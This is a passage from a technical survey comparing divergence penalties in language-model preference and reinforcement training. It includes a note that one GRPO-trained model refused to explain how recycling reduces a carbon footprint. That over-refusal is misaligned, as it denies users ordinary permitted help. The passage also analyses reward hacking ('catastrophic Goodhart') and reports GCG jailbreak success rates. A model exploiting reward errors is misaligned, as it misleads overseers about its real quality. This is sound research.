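Putting the penalty in the loss has the opposite fault, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed and so keeps only the second term of the gradient. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) work out the consequences for the common estimates of reverse KL. The simplest estimate, k1, is −log t. A popular alternative, k3, is t − 1 − log t, which has the same average but is usually less noisy.

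Differentiating k1 gives a gradient of zero on average, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of forward KL. A third estimate, ½(log t)², is a biased estimate of reverse KL, but differentiating it gives exactly the reverse-KL gradient. In small experiments where Tang and Munos could calculate the optimum, training with k3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum, βπ_ref/(λ − r), instead of the usual π*.

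In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested each estimate in each place by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The middle column below applies the gradient formula to a single token choice.

| Estimate and place | What training minimises on average | Training in practice |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
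| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to the estimator's bias and noise. The direction of the bias probably matters too, because subtracting forward KL encourages the policy to abandon the reference policy's behavior, and forward KL has no upper limit.

The comparison between the two stable versions is in effect a test of reverse KL against forward KL, though all four rows are called "reverse KL" in practice. With β = 0.05, reverse KL scored higher for both models. For Qwen, the relative gains were 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on science questions outside the training task. For Llama, they were 15.9% and 3.7%.

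This comparison is inexact because responses are sequences. With k3 in the loss, each token's penalty is a forward KL, but the text before the token comes from the current policy. A forward KL over whole responses would take that text from the reference policy. The loss version also ignores how each token affects later penalties, even though an early word can lead the response into text that is very unlikely under the reference policy.

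*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* restores this missing part by basing each token's penalty on the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base trained this way solved 63.9% of AIME 2024 competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% when trained with the usual k3 loss. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the usual loss did better, with 46.5% against 41.1%.

In the same experiments, putting the KL penalty in the reward made training collapse at all three model sizes, although Shah and colleagues found that version best. The likely reason is that GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. A penalty inside the reward changes that divisor, which changes how much weight correct answers get. In their main runs, Shah and colleagues subtracted an average but did not rescale.

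A comparison should therefore report the estimator and where the penalty entered the code, since "GRPO with a KL penalty" can mean either direction.

### Tests on problems with checkable answers

Many newer experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, so no reward model is needed. RLVR uses the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy as preference-based alignment does, though its data are not preferences. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model whose answers have become less varied tends to do well at pass@1 and badly when k is large.

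*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compares reverse and forward KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems. With the k3 estimate, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%) and AIME 2024 (32.2% against 22.3%). Forward KL scored higher on AIME 2025 (18.9% against 11.8%). The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

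Reverse KL led by 4.6 points on average across the six benchmarks. But subtracting a rough baseline from the penalty, which was meant only to centre the training signal, also lowered reverse KL's score by 4.6 points. This detail of the estimator therefore mattered about as much as the direction of the KL divergence.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with forward KL clearly beating reverse KL. However, its penalty pulled the policy towards an adjusted copy of itself, designed to protect unlikely but promising tokens, rather than towards the original model. Reverse KL forced the policy to imitate this makeshift distribution closely, while forward KL only discouraged it from dropping the protected tokens. Which direction of KL works better may depend on how good the reference distribution is.

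In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for changing the divergence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, then tested it on similar queries (Bird), queries for unfamiliar databases (Spider) and mathematics.

| Model | Bird, first answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
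| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon preserved the model's other abilities far better, without reducing accuracy on the training task. But the experiment also changed where the penalty applied. The new terms covered only correct answers that the model had produced before training, on prompts it had then answered correctly at least six times out of eight. Harder prompts had no penalty. With forward KL, this amounts to ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct answers.

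The amount of such rehearsal made a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept Jensen-Shannon but applied both the rehearsal and the reinforcement learning to every prompt, pass@16 rose from 72.4% to 76.6% on Bird and from 84.1% to 90.3% on Spider, but first-answer accuracy on Bird fell from 62.8% to 57.4%. The change of data affected Bird's pass@16 more than any change of divergence in the table.

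A more direct comparison found little difference between KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, added each penalty to GRPO on two Qwen models and tested the results on four benchmarks. KL did better in five of the eight comparisons and Jensen-Shannon in three. On Qwen3-4B, KL led by 43.3% to 40.0% on AIME 2026, and the scores were reversed on AIME 2025. Each contest has 30 problems, so a gap of 3.3 points is one problem. Accuracy collapsed under both penalties when training continued long enough.

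### Why the trained models can be more diverse than their targets

In the three-response example, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon gave the best response more probability than reverse KL did at β = 1. Yet models trained with these two penalties are often more diverse than those trained with reverse KL. Part of this conflict disappears when we distinguish between making a rare response likely and making it nearly certain. Suppose there are two responses, and the better one has a reference probability of 1%. The table shows how large its reward lead must be, as a multiple of β, for the optimal policy to give it a probability of 50% or 99%. As before, the generators have the same curvature at u = 1.

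| Penalty | Lead needed for 50% | Lead needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 2.0β | 99β |
| Jensen-Shannon | 2.1β | 9.2β |
| Reverse KL | 4.6β | 9.2β |

Forward KL lets a rare good response become common quickly, but heavily penalises eliminating the alternative. A test that counts how many kinds of answer survive would therefore favour forward KL, even where its optimum puts more probability on the most likely answer. Huang, Xu and Li prove that under both KL and Jensen-Shannon, one strategy gets nearly all the probability when its reward lead is large enough relative to β, so neither divergence guarantees diversity.

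Training probably explains the rest. The f-DPO training signal for a response scales with u·f''(u), which shrinks at high ratios under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon. Once a preferred response is 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, the signal to raise its probability further is only a hundredth as strong under forward KL as under reverse KL. Training therefore approaches the optimum very slowly, though the optimum itself may be sharply peaked. Sun and colleagues make the related point that forward KL puts the most weight on lowering the probability of rejected images relative to raising that of preferred ones, reverse KL puts the least, and Jensen-Shannon lies between them.

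Lowering the rejected response's probability also brings the forward-KL loss close to zero very early. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has made the rejected response 100 times less likely while leaving the preferred one unchanged. Under reverse KL, the preferred response's implied reward is higher by 0.46, and the loss for the pair has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.49. Jensen-Shannon is similar, with a lead of 0.39 and a loss of 0.52. Under forward KL, the lead is 9.9 and the loss is about 0.00005, so further training on this pair would barely change the model. A 100-token response becomes 100 times less likely when each token's probability falls by only about 4.5% on average.

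This would explain the pattern in Wang and colleagues' results rather well. Jensen-Shannon, whose loss behaves like reverse KL's here, gave nearly the same accuracy and entropy as reverse KL. Models trained with forward KL kept their outputs diverse but learned little. The α-divergences fell between forward and reverse KL, both in how their losses behave and in their results.

Stopping early can preserve diversity without changing the divergence. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that once a model can solve a problem, further training on it only concentrates probability on the solutions it already samples most. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had not yet answered correctly, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. The main GRPO run on Lean had no penalty. In that case, as *Uniform-Correct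 Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the objective favours no particular mixture of correct answers, so how much variety survives depends on the training path.

The simplest possible explanation for the differences in results is that the penalties were not equally strict, and few comparisons rule it out. Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 for reverse KL, because values above 0.02 held back learning, and 0.2 for the Jensen-Shannon results in the table. When they also set Jensen-Shannon's coefficient to 0.01, its pass@16 on Bird was 68.1%, below reverse KL's 71.8%. Even with equal coefficients, the comparison is not fair, because the two penalty terms covered different prompts.

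Reverse KL can preserve diversity when β is large. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, on Qwen2.5-0.5B. On a task called PantryPlan, β = 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 82.5%. The untrained model's diversity score was 0.91. A method that rehearsed stored correct solutions had a diversity score of 0.56 and a pass@8 of 79.7%. But on a second task, MathIR, β = 0.3 cut pass@8 to 20.7%, while rehearsal reached 81.6%.

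*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. A KL penalty preserves diversity but lowers training accuracy somewhat, a tradeoff that is worthwhile only if the original model is reasonably capable. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reverse KL itself causes collapse. Determining whether forward KL or Jensen-Shannon preserves more diversity would require a comparison at matched accuracy.

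## Which divergence does a preference loss estimate between good and bad responses?

A preference dataset contains preferred and rejected responses, whose distributions we call D⁺ and D⁻. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that many alignment losses estimate a divergence between these two distributions. The divergence depends only on the data. Training improves the estimate by making the policy better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones.

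### The variational bound

The convex conjugate of a generator f is

f*(t) = sup_u {t·u − f(u)}.

It follows that f(u) ≥ t·u − f*(t) for every u and t. Now let u be the density ratio P(y)/Q(y), and let t be a score T(y) that can differ from one response to another. Averaging both sides under Q turns the left side into D_f(P || Q). On the right, weighting T by P/Q and averaging under Q gives the average of T under P. So

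D_f(P || Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)].

Any score T(y) gives a lower bound on the divergence, and the best score, T(y) = f'(P(y)/Q(y)), gives the divergence itself. The bound suits preference data because estimating it requires only samples from P and Q, not their densities.

To get a training loss, take T = g(r), where r = β log(π/π_ref) is DPO's implied reward and g is an increasing function that keeps T in the range where f* is finite. The loss is

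−E_{D⁺}[g(r)] + E_{D⁻}[f*(g(r))].

If the policy can represent the best score, the minimum of this loss is −D_f(D⁺ || D⁻).

### Which loss gives which divergence

For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, f*(t) = −log(2 − e^t). Setting g(r) = log(2σ(r)) gives the loss −E_{D⁺}[log σ(r)] − E_{D⁻}[log σ(−r)], up to a constant. This is the ordinary logistic loss for a classifier that labels single responses as good or bad, and it is the core of binary classifier optimisation (BCO), an alternative to DPO. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), another alternative, uses σ(r) without the logarithm and estimates total variation.

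*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists six divergences with a suitable g for each. For each divergence, the table gives the resulting loss without constants and the implied reward that minimises it, where R = D⁺/D⁻. The squared Hellinger distance is the f-divergence with generator (√u − 1)².

| Divergence | Loss on a preferred response | Loss on a rejected response | Best implied reward |
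|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | −σ(r) | σ(r) | ∞ if R > 1, −∞ if R < 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −log σ(r) | −log σ(−r) | log R |
| KL(D⁺ \|\| D⁻) | −r | e^(r − 1) | log R + 1 |
| KL(D⁻ \|\| D⁺) | e^(−r) | r | log R |
| Squared Hellinger | e^(−r) | e^r | ½ log R |
| Chi-squared | −r | r + r²/4 | 2(R − 1) |

The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), where r is the best implied reward. For Jensen-Shannon and both directions of KL, this expression equals π_ref·R^(1/β), so switching among the three doesn't change the target policy. Switching from any of them to squared Hellinger has the same effect as doubling β. Only total variation and chi-squared give targets of a different form.

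DPO does not fit the template, because its loss depends on the difference between two implied rewards. Haldar and colleagues say only that it estimates a "DPO-induced divergence". But if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the lowest possible DPO loss is log 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs listed winner first and the same pairs listed loser first. Unlike BCO, which classifies single responses, DPO classifies the order of a pair.

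That difference affects the target policy. Suppose every pair compares A with B, and people prefer A 60% of the time. A then makes up 60% of the preferred responses and 40% of the rejected ones, so R is 1.5 for A and 0.67 for B. With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, DPO's optimum produces A 60% of the time. The formula π_ref·R^(1/β) gives 69%, and total variation gives 100%.

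The formula also assumes that some policy can reach the best implied reward for every response, but no policy can do so here for the Jensen-Shannon loss. The best values, 0.41 and −0.41, would require probabilities of 0.75 and 0.33, which sum to 1.08. The best possible policy gives A a probability of about 68%. The minimum loss therefore only approximately equals the divergence, though the gap is small in this example.

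### KLDO

Haldar, Wang and colleagues used the framework to design a new loss, the KL-divergence optimiser (KLDO):

−E_{D⁺}[r] + log E_{D⁻}[e^r].

This is the loss for KL(D⁺ || D⁻) in the table after adding the best possible constant to r. Adding a further constant to r doesn't change the loss, so the problem of probabilities that sum to 1.08 disappears. In the gradient, each rejected response has a weight proportional to e^r, so training pushes hardest against the rejected responses that the policy still favours. Taking the logarithm of an average over a small batch biases the gradient, and KLDO reduces this bias by keeping a moving average.

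The argument for KL is that it stays sensitive when D⁺ and D⁻ are far apart, as they are for refusals and harmful answers. Papernotes' *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, a summary of the paper, describes DPO's divergence as levelling off in that case and attributes DPO's weak safety results to this. But total variation and Jensen-Shannon are also bounded, and BCO, which estimates Jensen-Shannon, did almost as well as KLDO.

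### Separating safe prompts from harmful ones

After safety training, a model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts tend to form separate clusters. Haldar, Wang and colleagues measured the separation between them with the Bhattacharyya distance. This is the negative logarithm of a measure of overlap, so a distance of 4 means an overlap of about 0.02.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Papernotes gives the following results. The last two columns show how often harmful prompts from two test sets succeeded.

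| Loss | Separation | AdvBench | SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.62% | 59.13% |
| KTO | 4.25 | 0.96% | 56.90% |
| BCO | 11.77 | 0.58% | 45.42% |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.19% | 49.78% |

Across five models, KLDO had the best average rank (1.4), followed by BCO (1.6), while DPO came last (3.8). Greater separation was associated with a lower success rate for SALAD attacks (correlation −0.82).

The choice of data mattered at least as much as the loss. Compliance-refusal data pair a refusal with a compliant response, and the refusal is preferred if the request is harmful and the compliant response if it is harmless. Ordinary preference data often pair two answers that differ only in quality. With KLDO, Qwen had a separation of 9.19 on compliance-refusal data and 3.34 on preference data, with overall robustness scores of 92 and 61. For Llama 3.2, the robustness scores were 95 and 31.

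Haldar, Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy implicitly classifies prompts as safe or harmful, and that compliance-refusal data make this classification at least as confident as preference data do. The implicit classification is plausible even without the theorem, since a model can't refuse only the harmful requests unless it represents which requests are harmful. The theorem does not determine how far apart the clusters of safe and harmful prompts should be.

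Haldar, Mei and colleagues later trained Qwen2.5 models on the same compliance-refusal data with all six losses. They also used a harder version of AdvBench, in which an algorithm called GCG searches for text that makes the attack succeed.

| Loss | Separation, 7B | AdvBench + GCG, 7B | SALAD, 7B | AdvBench + GCG, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.77 | 37.2% | 78.9% | 86.0% |
| KTO | 5.99 | 21.3% | 68.4% | 54.5% |
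| Total variation | 13.46 | 11.6% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| BCO | 8.53 | 14.3% | 45.0% | 30.1% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 9.14 | 16.7% | 54.0% | 23.2% |
| KL(D⁺ \|\| D⁻) | 8.29 | 22.1% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| KL(D⁻ \|\| D⁺) | 14.34 | 1.2% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Squared Hellinger | 10.89 | 11.5% | 38.7% | 1.1% |
| Chi-squared | 17.33 | 0.0% | 16.2% | 13.6% |

These results do not support the argument for KL(D⁺ || D⁻), which was the least robust of the six divergences at both sizes. It may have done poorly because, at the start of training (r = 0), the plain KL loss pushes rejected responses down only 37% as hard as it pushes preferred ones up. KLDO's version pushes equally hard in both directions, so the weak result may not apply to it.

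KTO and the total variation loss estimate the same divergence, yet GCG attacks on the smaller model succeeded 54.5% of the time after training with KTO and 17.2% after training with the total variation loss. KTO also subtracts a moving reference point from the implied reward, and such details evidently matter a lot. The two directions of KL have the same optimal policy in theory, so the large difference between them must come from training or limits on what a policy can represent. The loss for KL(D⁻ || D⁺) keeps pushing down the probability of rejected responses however rare they become, while the loss for KL(D⁺ || D⁻) pushes less and less.

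Separation does not reliably predict safety across individual losses. On the 1.5B model, KL(D⁺ || D⁻) produced a separation of 13.0, compared with 9.4 for BCO, but attacks succeeded much more often against the KL model.

### When there are rewards but no pairs

In reinforcement learning, each response has a reward but no label. f-GRPO, the algorithm that Haldar, Mei and colleagues propose, constructs D⁺ and D⁻ from the rewards. It samples a group of responses from the current policy and treats those with above-average rewards as good and the others as bad. With μ for the average reward, the two distributions are

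D⁺ ∝ max(r − μ, 0)·e^r and D⁻ ∝ max(μ − r, 0)·e^(−r),

where r is now the actual reward. Because the samples come from the policy and not from D⁺ or D⁻, the algorithm weights each one by a softmax over the group of ±r − log π_old(y), where π_old is the policy that produced the samples. Rare responses therefore count for more. If the code uses the probabilities of whole responses, this correction could easily swamp the reward. A difference of 10 in log-probability, which is ordinary for long responses, changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000, while a correct answer with a reward of 1 gains a factor of only 2.7 over a wrong one.

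No response is both above and below average, so D⁺ and D⁻ never overlap. The divergence between them is therefore at its maximum, f(0) + f'(∞), whatever the rewards are. (The paper gives f'(∞) alone, which would make KL(D⁻ || D⁺) zero for distributions that don't overlap.) So the estimated divergence doesn't indicate how good the policy is, and the choice of f matters only because it changes the updates.

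Haldar, Mei and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples, every round of f-GRPO produces a policy with a higher average reward than the reference policy. For their functions g, they also prove that each round keeps only the responses whose reward was above the previous round's average, so the average rises until only the highest-reward responses remain. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the average starts at 0.13. The first round drops the first response, leaving probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an average of 1.3. The second round leaves only the third response.

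This happens for any β, so the result that guarantees improvement also guarantees the collapse that the KL penalty was meant to prevent. The proof allows the implied reward to become infinite, but this cannot happen for any response that the reference policy can produce, because the policy's probability cannot exceed 1. Actual training will therefore stop short of this limit.

On mathematics problems, f-GRPO did slightly better than GRPO. Over six combinations of model and training set, the Jensen-Shannon version of f-GRPO had the best average rank, at about 3.0 out of 8, while GRPO averaged 4.9. Accuracy often differed by around one percentage point. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on the LIMR dataset solved 60.6% of MATH500 problems with GRPO and between 61.2% and 61.9% with the six versions of f-GRPO.

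Safety training with a learned reward model alone worked poorly. After GRPO, the smaller Qwen model refused even to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Yet GCG attacks still succeeded against it 98% of the time, so the test may have counted its unusual refusals as successful attacks. Averaging the f-GRPO loss with the loss on labelled pairs worked much better. With KL(D⁻ || D⁺), SALAD attacks on the 7B model succeeded 4.8% of the time under this combined loss, compared with 35.5% for f-GRPO alone and 8.8% for labelled pairs alone.

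### Ranked lists

If an annotator ranks five responses, the third is better than two and worse than two. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) includes it in both the good distribution D⁺ and the bad distribution D⁻, with different weights. The paper's method, f-RPO, picks rank i out of k as the good response with probability proportional to k − i, then picks a lower rank j as the bad one with probability proportional to j − i. The top response makes up 40% of D⁺ and none of D⁻, the third makes up 20% of D⁺ and 13% of D⁻, and the last makes up none of D⁺ and 54% of D⁻.

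The optimal policy has the same form as before, with R now the ratio of these two distributions. Haldar, Xing and Song prove that a better response never has a lower implied reward at the optimum. The policy's own probabilities follow the ranking only if β is small enough for differences in implied reward to outweigh the reference policy's probabilities. If the reference policy makes the worse of two responses e¹⁰ times as likely as the better one, and their implied rewards differ by 0.5, β can be at most 0.05. The proof assumes that the candidates are independent samples from one distribution, but the experiments always used one response from each of five differently configured generators.

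The training set contained 1,675 prompts, with rankings from a reward model. The main measure was the Spearman correlation between the true ranking and the order of the trained model's probabilities per token, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results were:

| Method | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.031 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 |
| DPO extended to rankings | 0.113 |
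| f-RPO, KL(D⁻ \|\| D⁺) | 0.165 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 |
| f-RPO, chi-squared | 0.105 |
| f-RPO, Jensen-Shannon | 0.104 |
| f-RPO, squared Hellinger | 0.094 |
| f-RPO, KL(D⁺ \|\| D⁻) | 0.093 |

Only two of the six divergences beat the ranked version of DPO, and the researchers then tested those two on larger models. On Qwen2.5-7B, they scored 0.483 and 0.486, against 0.453 for ranked DPO and 0.439 before training. The differences were larger when a GPT-4.1 mini judge compared each trained model's responses with those from before training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, total variation won 81% of these comparisons and ranked DPO won 57%.

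KL(D⁻ || D⁺) did well in both the safety and the ranking experiments, which makes it the most promising of the six. All of this evidence comes from one research group and from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### What the two distributions depend on

D⁺ and D⁻ depend on which responses are compared as well as on people's preferences. In the 60/40 example, every pair contained both A and B. If both responses were instead sampled independently from a policy that produces A and B equally often, A would make up only 55% of the preferred responses, as in the earlier calculation, and 45% of the rejected ones. With β = 1, the formula's optimum for Jensen-Shannon would fall from 69% to 60%, even though people's preferences would be the same. DPO's optimum would stay at 60%, because a pair of identical responses adds only a constant to its loss.

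*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki) estimates the ratio D⁺/D⁻ directly, so it doesn't need to assume the Bradley-Terry model. This removes one possible source of error, but the ratio still depends on which responses the annotators saw.

The optimal policy, π_ref·R^(1/β), equals D⁺ if β = 1 and the rejected responses follow the reference policy. Otherwise, it generally differs from D⁺, and training amplifies whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones, including features that nobody meant to reward. For example, if every preferred answer in a dataset opened with an apology and no rejected answer did, D⁺ and D⁻ would not overlap, and a policy could reduce the Jensen-Shannon loss substantially just by learning to apologise.

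Guarantees about the optimum may also have little bearing on a trained network. Mohri and Zhong prove that, for classes of smoothly varying functions typical of neural networks, reducing a standard preference loss to zero can still leave many pairs in the wrong order. They recommend requiring a minimum margin between the two responses' scores, with a smaller margin for responses that mean nearly the same thing.

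## How far can each divergence limit the damage from a wrong reward?

Training maximises an estimated reward r, but people care about the true reward r*. Let e = r − r* be the error for each response, and write E_ref for an average over the reference policy's responses. Then for any policy π,

E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*] = (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) − (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]).

The first bracket is the apparent improvement. The second is the growth in mean error, which is the part of the apparent improvement that isn't real. An error that is the same for every response cancels out. A penalty protects against a wrong reward if a small divergence from the reference policy guarantees a small growth in mean error.

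### One inequality for each divergence

| Divergence | Growth in mean error is at most | Assumption about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | √(2σ²·KL(π \|\| π_ref)) | sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under π_ref |
| Chi-squared, D | √(2·D·Var(e)) | finite variance under π_ref |
| Jensen-Shannon | range(e)·√(2·JS) | bounded |
| Wasserstein, W | L·W | changes by at most L per unit of distance |

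An error is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Formally, with ē for the mean error under the reference policy, E_ref[exp(t(e − ē))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the KL inequality in this form. The proof starts from a fact about the usual objective, that J never exceeds β log Z. Putting t(e − ē) in place of the reward, with β = 1, gives

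E_π[e] − ē ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The best choice of t, √(2·KL)/σ, gives the bound in the table. If the error always lies in an interval of width M, we can take σ = M/2, and the bound becomes M√(KL/2). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) derives this bound from Pinsker's inequality.

For chi-squared, the mean error grows by E_ref[(u − 1)(e − ē)], because the density ratio u averages to 1 under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this growth is at most √(E_ref[(u − 1)²]·Var(e)), which equals √(2D·Var(e)). *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a similar bound, in which the mean error under the new distribution is at most √(1 + 2D) times the root-mean-square error under the old one.

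Like the calibration proof, the Jensen-Shannon bound uses the fact that total variation is at most √(2·JS). The mean error can change by at most the total variation times the range of the error. The range has to be finite, but Mroueh points out that most reward models have no built-in limit on their scores.

The Wasserstein bound follows from the definition of the distance if the reward model's error differs by at most L·d between responses a distance d apart. This assumption fails when a tiny edit makes a correct answer wrong without lowering the reward model's score, so the guarantee depends on how distance between responses is measured.

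Forward KL also gives a bound for bounded errors, range(e)·√(KL(π_ref || π)/2). Mroueh's version for unbounded errors requires the scores to be sub-Gaussian under the trained policy. This version is hard to use as a guarantee because nobody can check the trained policy's tails before training it.

All these inequalities limit damage but don't guarantee improvement, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* stresses for KL. They apply equally to the true reward, so a tight limit on the divergence also limits how much better the policy can get.

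Developers usually set a penalty strength β instead of a limit on the divergence, but one leads to the other. Suppose the trained policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective. Then β·KL is no larger than the rise in estimated reward, which the first inequality limits to σ_r√(2·KL), where σ_r is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the estimated reward. So KL is at most 2σ_r²/β², and the mean error grows by at most

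2·σ_e·σ_r/β.

The same steps give the same formula for chi-squared, but with standard deviations in place of sub-Gaussian parameters, so the chi-squared guarantee needs a weaker assumption. Neither guarantee limits the damage much at common settings. With β = 0.1 and σ_r = 1, both allow the mean error to grow by up to 20σ_e.

### Moving 1% of the probability

Suppose a reward model badly overrates a set of responses that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples, and training moves 1% of the probability onto that set. The remaining responses keep their relative proportions, so u is 10⁷ on the overrated set and about 0.99 elsewhere. In the second column, the set is far rarer. For comparison, the last column gives the divergences for a policy that draws 100 responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Most of these divergences come from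 formulas that Mroueh lists for best-of-n sampling, and they assume no two responses tie.

| Divergence | 1% moved to a set of probability 10⁻⁹ | 1% moved to a set of probability 10⁻¹⁸ | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.15 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Forward KL | 0.010 | 0.010 | 94 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.61 |
| Chi-squared | 50,000 | 5 × 10¹³ | 25 |

Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon barely depend on how rare the overrated responses were. Moving 1% of the probability to any responses adds at most −log 0.99, or 0.010, to forward KL and at most 0.01·log 2, or 0.007, to Jensen-Shannon. If the error has no upper limit, the policy can move that 1% to responses whose error exceeds any number T, which raises the mean error by roughly 0.01·T. So when the error is unbounded, limiting either divergence doesn't limit the mean error.

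This is true even when the errors have light tails. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, moving 1% of the probability to responses with errors above 100σ raises the mean error by about σ. The reverse KL is about 50, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is still 0.0035.

With forward KL or Jensen-Shannon as the penalty, the objective has no optimum if the estimated reward is unbounded above. Their link functions have a ceiling, so λ would have to exceed every reward minus a constant, which no finite λ can do. Huang, Xu and Li reach a compatible conclusion in their analysis of strategy collapse, calling forward KL "vulnerable" and Jensen-Shannon "extremely vulnerable" to excessive rewards. A real model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum, but that maximum may be far above any reward seen in ordinary samples.

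The reverse KL penalty for moving a given amount of probability onto a rare set of responses grows only logarithmically with the set's rarity. A limit of 3.6, just enough to allow best-of-100 sampling, would also let a policy move about 20% of its probability onto the one-in-a-billion set. A chi-squared limit of 25 would let it move about 0.02%.

Whether anyone needs that much protection depends on how the errors are distributed. If we know only their standard deviation, σ, the mean error on a set of responses with probability 10⁻⁹ could be about 31,600σ. Moving 1% of the probability there would then raise the mean error by 316σ, which is the most the chi-squared inequality allows. If the errors are normal, the worst billionth of responses has a mean error of only about 6.2σ. The same move then raises the mean error by 0.06σ, well within the 0.55σ that the KL inequality allows.

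### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, limiting reverse KL does not limit the mean estimated reward. For any M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean estimated reward above M and a reverse KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

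The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses contribute at least c to the mean, however high the threshold. If F̄(t) is their original probability, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t)·log(1/F̄(t)).

In a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so their ratio goes to zero as the threshold t rises. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, except for very rare responses with extremely high scores.

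If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with vanishing KL divergence from the reference model has almost the same mean true reward as that model, so all the apparent improvement is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The same construction tests chi-squared. Take a Pareto distribution, whose tail is F̄(t) = t^(−a), with a > 1 so that the mean is finite. Moving a share c/t of the probability beyond t gives

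D ≈ ½·(c/t)²/t^(−a) = ½·c²·t^(a−2).

When a is above 2, this divergence grows with the threshold, so chi-squared rules out the shift at high thresholds. When a is below 2, the divergence shrinks to zero and chi-squared fails just as KL does. When a is exactly 2, the divergence stays constant for this shift, but a policy that spreads the extra probability over many thresholds can still raise the mean without limit. Chi-squared therefore limits the damage only when a is above 2, which is also when the variance is finite. The table uses c = 10.

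| Exponent a | Threshold t | Rise in mean reward | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁴ | 15 | 0.020 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 15 | 0.0003 | 50,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 10⁴ | 30 | 0.006 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 10⁶ | 30 | 0.00008 | 0.05 |

A penalty on a higher power of the density ratio covers heavier tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

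log(E_ref[u^α])/(α − 1).

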